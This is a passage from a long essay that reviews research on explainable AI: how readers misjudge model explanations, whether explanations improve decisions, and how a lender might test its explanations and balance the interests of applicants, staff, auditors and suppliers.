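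Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it. A small follow-up supports this. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while doing the realistic task, and eight of them preferred the photographs again. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

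Researchers often test letters by sitting beside a reader and asking them to talk through the text. This can show the lender which words confuse people, but applicants will probably read less carefully at home.

### Experts misread explanations too

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, who seem the easiest audience to serve. They gave eleven participants a model that predicted income from 1994 US census data, along with either SHAP or a tool that charted a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers had built common problems into the exercise, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the charts at that age.

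Only four of the eleven noticed anything wrong with the ages, and on average they found 2.5 of the six problems. But they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A survey asked 197 data scientists what the axes represented in charts meant to explain a model. Depending on the type of chart, 2% to 6% described the score axis accurately, and about half did not understand it at all. Half the participants saw manipulated charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than the participants who saw the real charts, but about as willing to deploy it.

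People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Confidence in reading the charts correlated with accuracy at 0.49, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Evaluators can therefore use confidence to identify people who may need help, but should not use it to decide whether an explanation passes.

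In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course in the United States with 83 online workers of similar age and education who knew nothing about programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in plain English, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of numbers.

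The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the viewers this or which number belonged to which move. Even so, the AI students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. The online workers showed no clear preference on intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the AI students were more inclined to trust them too much.

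The experiment measured impressions, so it does not show which group understood more. The students' ranking is worrying because anyone could have understood very little from unlabelled numbers. The students seem to have learned from their technical education that such figures mean something, but not how to tell what these figures meant.

Knowledge of the subject can have a different effect from knowledge of AI. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether offenders would reoffend. When participants knew something about the task, explanations that showed each input's contribution were better at helping them understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. An engineer doing well with an attribution chart therefore doesn't show that a loan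 officer will, or vice versa. When the lender recruits experts for its tests, it should say what they are experts in, and it can use the scheme proposed by Suresh and colleagues to do so.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Haag (2025) pooled experiments in which people classified cases with the help of AI. Participants did better with explained advice than with no help, but the explanations were not the main reason. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a later meta-analysis from the same university, reaches a similar conclusion. Adding explanations to the AI's advice improved performance only slightly, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate.

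This mostly confirms the older results, though individual experiments can still find a benefit. In the study of meals, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with its advice, and 74% with both advice and an explanation. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports a gain. But a lender cannot assume that adding an explanation will improve its officers' decisions.

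*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) helps to explain why the results vary. It reanalyses two earlier experiments to see how much the explanations could have added to what people already knew. All three explanations reliably improved decisions when people had to spot deceptive texts. The explanations made little difference when people judged whether texts were positive or negative, because they contained hardly any useful information that people had not already taken into account. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing.

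A loan officer who already looks at income, debts and missed payments will learn little from a chart that lists all three. If the officer's typical mistake is to overlook documents that contradict the recorded income, the lender should highlight the contradiction.

Explaining an AI's advice may also not be the best way to improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looked at 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people received explained advice and made 50,390 decisions. It compared their accuracy with that of a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and human judgment breaks the tie if they disagree. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse in a task about fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and so were little use as tie-breakers. A lender whose officers are good at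 judging applications could try this procedure before spending more on charts, though it would still owe applicants an explanation.

### Explanations written by language models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the strongest recent result in favour of explanations. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

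| Help that participants received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% |
| The answer and its estimated probability | 47.0% |
| The answer and an explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| The answer and an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and answered correctly 47.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. These figures match their overall accuracy of 72.5% (0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5%). They were the only group that did better than the AI alone, and they also rated their explanations highest, so in this case people's sense of understanding matched their performance.

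LSAT questions probably suit explanations unusually well. Everything needed to answer one is on the page, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A loan officer has no similar way to check a claim about whether someone will repay. Even in this experiment, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read an explanation written to persuade. A lender that asks a language model for a "convincing" explanation of a score may therefore make its officers less likely to be more accurate than the model that produced the score.

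Many studies still measure whether people like what they read. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, found written explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or very confident. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines perceived understanding and perceived trust. Such results are useful to designers who want people to read the text at all, but they cannot show that readers will notice a mistake.

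AI judges are not a safe substitute for human participants. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models judged whether predictions were reliable. On cases unlike those the system had learned from, they were right 30% of the time without a written explanation and 15% of the time with one. One of the judges, GPT-4o, almost never recognised an unreliable prediction. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which is old, but the lender would still have to show that an AI judge makes the same mistakes as its applicants before using one in their place.

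### Which results carry over to other audiences

Overtrust in explanations seems to be widespread. Kaur (2024) cites studies in which both machine-learning practitioners and lay users misused explanation tools and misjudged the data and the model. The gap between how well people feel they understand and how well they perform has also appeared in groups as different as data scientists and people judging meals. A lender can reasonably expect both problems in any audience, including its own engineers.

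A particular explanation format may not work equally well for everyone. The AI students and the online workers disagreed about the same robots, and experience changed how well data scientists read the same charts. The study of meals showed that similar participants can prefer a different explanation when the task changes. The size of an effect is unlikely to carry over to a new setting, because it depends on how much the readers already know and how often the AI is wrong.

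Most experiments use paid online participants, who differ in important ways from this lender's applicants and staff. In the study of meals, people earned $2 for a task of about seven minutes or $5 for one of about ten, and lost nothing if they were wrong, whereas a refused applicant may lose a home. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its sample from the general public, who had little interest in the quality of the data they were checking. It suggests that professionals who do such work might be less willing to accept a language model's explanations.

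Applicants also have a different task. In nearly all these experiments, participants decide whether to follow an AI's advice, but an applicant receives a decision that somebody has already made and has to compare the explanation with their own life. If the explanation gives their income as €2,400, they may know from their payslip that it is €2,900. An online participant reading about an invented person has no payslip to check, so the experiment cannot test the knowledge that matters most.

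Doctors and judges have training, see similar cases for years and answer for their mistakes. This could make them better at catching errors, or routine and lack of time could make them worse. A ten-minute experiment can't show which. Professionals can also learn from the results of their decisions, but *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies only ten studies that told participants during the main task how well they were doing. Online experiments are still a good, cheap way to rule out a confusing draft of an explanation. A lender, for example, then has to test the remaining version on the people who will use it.

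### A test plan for the lender

The table lists one test for each audience. The pass marks are judgements, and the lender should set its own before it sees any results.

| Audience | Task | Pass mark | Sign of false understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | Read a trial letter about their own application with one wrong figure in it, and say what they would do next | 80% dispute the wrong figure, and at most 10% of those with a correct letter dispute anything in it | They call the letter clear and plan to earn more, without noticing the mistake |
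| Loan officers | Decide 40 past applications, including 10 where documents in the file contradict the data behind the score | They follow 90% of the sound scores and correct 70% of the faulty ones | They are as confident about the faulty scores as about the sound ones |
| Managers who set the risk limit | Say which of 10 applicants the lender would newly refuse if the limit fell from 40% to 35%, and why it should refuse them | 9 right out of 10, with a reason based on the lender's policy | They give the score itself as the reason |
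| Developers | Find six faults that a colleague has planted in a copy of the training data | Five faults, with at most one false alarm | They have a plausible story for a chart whose labels the colleague has shuffled |
| Examiners | Compare two versions of the model, one of which uses addresses to the disadvantage of one group | They pick the right version, with evidence that another examiner can reproduce | They approve a version because its inputs do not include race or gender |

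For the first test, the lender can recruit volunteers from among recent applicants. It should tell them that the letter is a trial and will not affect any loan, but not that it may contain a mistake, because people read differently when they are looking for mistakes. They should read it at home, with their own papers available. Afterwards the lender has to tell them about any mistake in their letter. Some volunteers must receive a correct letter, because otherwise someone who disputes everything would get a perfect result.

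Another group should receive only a refusal and the list of recorded data. If this group spots the wrong figure just as often, the rest of the letter does not help people spot it, although it may still tell them why the lender refused them.

The loan officers' test can include refused applicants, even though nobody knows whether they would have repaid, because the correct score can be worked out from the documents. An officer who follows every score would be right in 30 of the 40 cases, so an overall mark of 75% would not show understanding. Correcting 70% of the faulty scores is more than participants managed in the experiments on meals or the LSAT, but officers have the documents and should know the work. The developers' pass mark is also demanding, since the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues found fewer than half of the problems. If the lender's engineers do no better,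 they need training or different tools. Regulators are unlikely to sit a lender's test, so an outside auditor can take it instead.

The precision of the result depends on the number of participants. If 40 out of 50 applicants spot the wrong figure, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The lender also needs separate results for people who read poorly or use a screen reader, because the average can be good even if none of them can understand the letter.

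Once the letter is in use, the lender can count how many applicants report mistakes and how many of those reports are correct. It should not treat a fall in appeals as success, because an explanation can also discourage people who have good grounds to appeal. When an update changes how the model scores people, the lender has to rerun the affected tests.

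## When explaining to one group harms another

Audiences' interests sometimes conflict, although so far giving one audience a better explanation has not harmed the others. A letter that reassures refused applicants can leave mistakes uncorrected, and advice that helps one applicant qualify can help another hide a debt.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. In it, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

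On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they had read how it reached its recommendation. Both figures are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people still leaned towards appealing on average.

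A general account of how the AI works does little to help people judge whether a particular ruling is right, yet it lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the more specific explanation. The researchers think explanations mainly make people feel the process is fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. But the participants only imagined losing a case. People who have really lost one know facts about it that no scenario contains, so the figures are a weak guide to how many people would appeal.

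*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes ADELE, a pilot system that helps judges in Italy and Bulgaria analyse case law and predict outcomes. ADELE cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction, so it gives its users a general description. If a court gave the losing side only that description, they might be less willing to appeal but no better able to find a mistake.

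An explanation can make a refusal seem fairer without giving any information. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany refusals from public authorities, such as a letter telling a mother that her child had no place at a bilingual daycare centre. Some letters gave no reason, and some said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". Mentioning the regulations raised the fairness rating by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, about a third of the 1.02-point increase from giving the actual reason. The experiment did not measure appeals.

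Fewer appeals are a good result if the people who stop appealing had no case. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them by mistake. The table uses invented figures to compare a bare refusal with two letters.

| | Bare refusal | Informative letter | Soothing letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from the 100 people refused by mistake | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Appeals from the other 900 | 270 | 130 | 180 |
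| All appeals | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes among refusals that nobody appealed | 70 of 700 (10%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

Both letters cut appeals by a third, so a lender that counts only appeals can't tell them apart. It can if an independent reviewer rechecks a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. After the informative letter, mistakes are rarer in that sample than among all refusals, because the people with a good case have appealed. After the soothing letter, mistakes are as common in the sample as among all refusals, so the letter hasn't helped anyone judge whether to appeal. With these figures, a sample of 200 files would usually show the difference.

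Courts could do the same, but they may not be checking. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that the justice system measures AI by its efficiency, not by whether it helps people with their legal problems. The soothing letter would count as a success by that standard.

### Biased models that look fair

An explanation can also persuade someone who is supposed to protect the affected person, such as a loan officer or a judge. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass, regardless of their grades.

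Eighty-three people each reviewed eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. Another group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar past candidates. All the information shown to the groups was true, but none of it revealed the rule.

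The people who saw the most followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody in any group worked out the whole rule. The accuracy statistics were especially misleading because the model was right 93.7% of the time, less often than the 94.8% achieved by predicting a pass for everybody.

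The sample was small and the model was an extreme case, but a lender that checks its explanations only for false statements would miss this problem.

Explanations can mislead experts too. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested people who worked in law and criminal justice on a bail model that used race and gender. Participants who saw an explanation that left out both and listed acceptable factors, such as earlier time in jail, were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. Such an explanation can match the model's decisions closely because other facts about defendants correlate with their race and gender.

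Showing users the bias directly seems to be the best remedy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that people made fairer parole decisions when charts showed them how the AI was biased, and concluded that they were deliberately correcting for the bias. The charts also appeared to make the tool less usable. At the lender, officers would bear that inconvenience while applicants benefited from the charts, so the officers' satisfaction is a bad basis for deciding whether to include them. The lender should also print a simple comparison beside every accuracy figure, because if 90% of borrowers repay, a model that is right 90% of the time may be no better than approving everyone.

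### When applicants game the model

Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry that applicants who understand its model too well will game it. In the earlier calculation, the lender refused an applicant because of an estimated 47.5% risk of default. The lender tells the applicant that €153 less in monthly debt payments would have been enough for approval.

Suppose the applicant's recorded payments then fall by €200. The formula now gives a risk of 37.8%, below the limit of 40%, and the lender approves the loan. If the payments fell because the applicant finished paying for a car, they have €200 more each month, and the explanation has helped both them and the lender. But they may have borrowed from a brother to pay off the car, and now repay him €200 a month that doesn't appear in any credit record. Their finances are then as tight as before, and if the formula is right about the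 effect of debt, their real risk is still 47.5%.

A change is a real improvement if it alters the circumstances that the input represents, and gaming if it alters only the input. Some cases fall in between, such as spreading a debt over more years, which lowers the monthly payments but usually increases the total the applicant has to repay.

Some inputs give people hardly any way to make a real improvement. The credit model that Evite and colleagues heard about used how often customers logged in to the bank's app. A customer who learns this can log in every morning without becoming any more likely to repay. If enough people do so, logins no longer predict repayment and the lender makes more bad loans. Honest applicants then face higher interest or stricter limits because of the gaming.

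Lenders' worry about gaming is legitimate, but it justifies less secrecy than they might like. Someone contesting a refusal needs the recorded data and the main reason, which are of little use for gaming because they describe the past. Someone trying to game the system mostly wants to know how far they are from the limit. A lender could therefore always disclose the data, and ask for evidence before accepting a sudden improvement, such as three months of bank statements, which would probably show the payments to the brother. Withholding the distance to the limit is riskier in the EU, where the Court of Justice has suggested giving people this kind of information.

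A lender does better still by choosing inputs that are hard to fake. If the easiest way to improve an input is to become a safer borrower, the lender can explain it to anyone. Secrecy also tends to fail over time, because brokers see many decisions and can work out what the lender rewards. Applicants who can afford a broker then learn how to game the model, while the rest don't know how to improve.

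### When the person with the most at stake must not know

The clearest case for keeping someone uninformed is a military scenario that Tomsett and colleagues describe. Armed forces use a machine learning system to find and recognise a person they plan to kill or capture. Analysts operate the system, a mission commander gives the order, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards. The target has more at stake than a loan applicant, but could use knowledge of how the system recognises people to avoid being killed or captured.

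If the operation is lawful, explaining the system to the target would defeat the operation's purpose, so a large stake does not always entitle someone to an explanation. But the paper defines the affected person as "the target, or agent identified as the target", which includes anyone the system has mistaken for the target. That person has a very strong reason to contest the decision but no opportunity to do so.

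The commander therefore needs a better explanation than a bank manager does, because a refused applicant may notice a mistake that the bank has missed, but here nobody outside the operation can. Before giving the order, the commander has to know how often the system mistakes one person for another and what it relied on this time. The tribunal needs a record of the same information, but it can only assign blame or change the procedure for next time.

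The lender's reasons for secrecy are much weaker. It can explain a refusal without defeating the purpose of lending, so it should withhold only the details that would help people cheat. Someone independent should be able to see those details.

### One blocked payment, several explanations

Conflicts also arise inside a single organisation. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a typical European bank that checks 4.2 million card payments a day for fraud. About 0.08% of the payments are fraudulent. The model catches 83% of these, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent, so it also flags roughly 1,100 legitimate payments every day.

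Compliance staff must be able to reconstruct any decision to block a payment in case a regulator asks. Fraud analysts need to see quickly what set off the alert so they can release legitimate payments. Customer-service agents need a plain sentence for the customer whose card has just been declined. Engineers want enough detail to find clusters of false alarms, for instance at one type of shop. The bank also has only 200 milliseconds to check each payment, which rules out some methods of explaining the decision on the spot.

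Mestre and colleagues rated five explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as how easy they are to audit, and combined the ratings into a score for each group. Analysts and customer-service agents share one score, weighted 60% on comprehensibility and 40% on whether people can act on the explanation. In the overall score, compliance and users each have a weight of 0.4, and engineers have a weight of 0.2.

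| Method | Compliance staff | Analysts and agents | Engineers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Similar past payments | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 |

The methods' overall scores are nearly the same, but their ratings differ sharply between groups. A bank that picked the highest total would choose extracted rules, the method rated worst for the people who deal with customers. The researchers rated the methods using their own judgement and did not test the ratings on users, so the differences between groups are more informative than the exact numbers.

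They recommend three methods. The bank would compute SHAP attributions for every payment, produce a counterfactual when a customer disputes a block or an analyst reviews it, and extract a set of rules every week for compliance staff. This division is sensible, but it does not remove every conflict.

In one of their sample counterfactuals, the bank would not have blocked the payment if the amount had been below £120 and the shop had been in the customer's home country. This would help an honest customer, but a thief pretending to be the customer would learn how much to spend next time. The agent therefore has to be sure who is calling before reading it out. Showing people similar past payments scores very well for comprehensibility, but it could reveal one customer's purchases to another. Tomsett and colleagues suggest restricting such explanations to certain roles for that reason.

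The analysis covers three groups but leaves out customers, who appear only as people the agents have to talk to. A customer who never disputes the block gets no counterfactual. Many people whose card fails will use another one, so the bank will hear about only some of its 1,100 daily mistakes.

Separate explanations can also contradict each other. The weekly rules are a simplified copy of the model, so they may give a different reason for a block than the one the customer heard on the phone. If the customer then complains to a regulator, the bank has two conflicting explanations of one decision. The bank can reduce this risk by storing a single record of each decision and checking every explanation against it.

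### When the supplier knows and the lender has to explain

The fraud team works for the bank that runs the model, but a lender that buys its credit model may owe applicants an explanation that only the supplier could give. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), write that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence. Companies tend to log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the threshold that turned the output into a decision. The supplier may also have changed the model between the refusal and the complaint, and without version records nobody can tell which version produced the result.

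The supplier has reasons to withhold a detailed explanation, which could help a competitor copy the model or show that the supplier was at fault. Withholding it harms the applicant. European courts can weigh a trade secret against an applicant's interests, but they can't examine how a decision was made if no one kept a record of it.

The lender has the most influence before it signs the contract. It should require the supplier to store the inputs, score, main reasons and model version for each decision, and to answer questions by a fixed deadline. Tomsett and colleagues note that an investigator may want to ask new "what if" questions of the system as it was when it made the decision, which can be very costly if the model changes continuously. The contract should therefore say how long the supplier will keep old versions, ideally for as long as applicants can still complain. The lender has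 to record the rest itself, including its risk limit on the day and anything a loan officer changed.

The lender could test this by running a few invented applications through the model, waiting until after the next update, and asking the supplier to explain one of the refusals. If the supplier can't do this for a customer it hopes to win, it is unlikely to do it for a refused applicant two years later. A small lender may not be able to impose such terms on a large supplier, but it could use a simple model of its own, which may be about as accurate if Rudin is right about this kind of data.

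### Can someone else understand on a person's behalf?

Separate explanations work well when audiences need different things and no one can misuse what they receive. They work less well when some of the information has to stay secret or the affected person could not follow it. In those cases, a representative can receive the full explanation instead.

Representatives differ in what they can do. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions and find a pattern that no applicant could see, but often works for the lender. A lawyer is loyal to one person, who usually has to pay. An ombudsman is independent and normally free to use, but steps in only after a complaint. A court can order a company to hand over secret material, though few people would go to court over a store card. A court can also fail as a representative if it does not get the information. In the Loomis case, neither the defendant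 nor the judges saw the formula behind the risk score.

There is a good argument that a representative's understanding is enough. People rely on experts all the time, and most patients could not check a surgeon's reasoning. If an explanation is meant to get mistakes corrected, it should go to whoever is best at finding them, which for discrimination is clearly an auditor. Metikoš and van Domselaar associate this emphasis on correcting errors with utilitarian theories of justice, which judge a procedure by its results.

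Representatives, however, do not have all the relevant facts. An applicant would spot a wrong income figure at once, but an auditor would have no reason to doubt it. People also have to suspect that something is wrong before they look for a lawyer or an ombudsman. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people need to know what the system is for and how the organisation uses it, as well as how it works, to decide whether to contest a decision. A representative who arrives after the complaint cannot help them decide whether to make it.

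Metikoš and van Domselaar describe theories that support another objection. On these theories, being able to contest a decision is valuable in itself, because it treats people as rational agents or as members of a community whose voice counts. A lender that never told applicants why it had refused them would therefore be treating them badly even if it corrected every mistake through an auditor. A fall in hopeless appeals would be welcome if people had understood and accepted the reasons, but not if they had merely given up.

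The court experiment shows how easily an institution could abuse this idea. Participants trusted the process more because they felt respected, and a court or a lender can produce that feeling with a well-written letter that contains no useful information. Respecting applicants has to mean giving them reasons they could dispute.

On balance, a representative can understand the model on an applicant's behalf, but applicants still need to know the recorded facts, the main reason for the refusal and how to object, because they can't use a representative without them. The lender could print the ombudsman's address in the refusal letter and show the fuller technical account to anyone the applicant appoints, if that person keeps it confidential. An applicant with a lawyer in the family would still have an advantage unless somebody pays for the help the others need.
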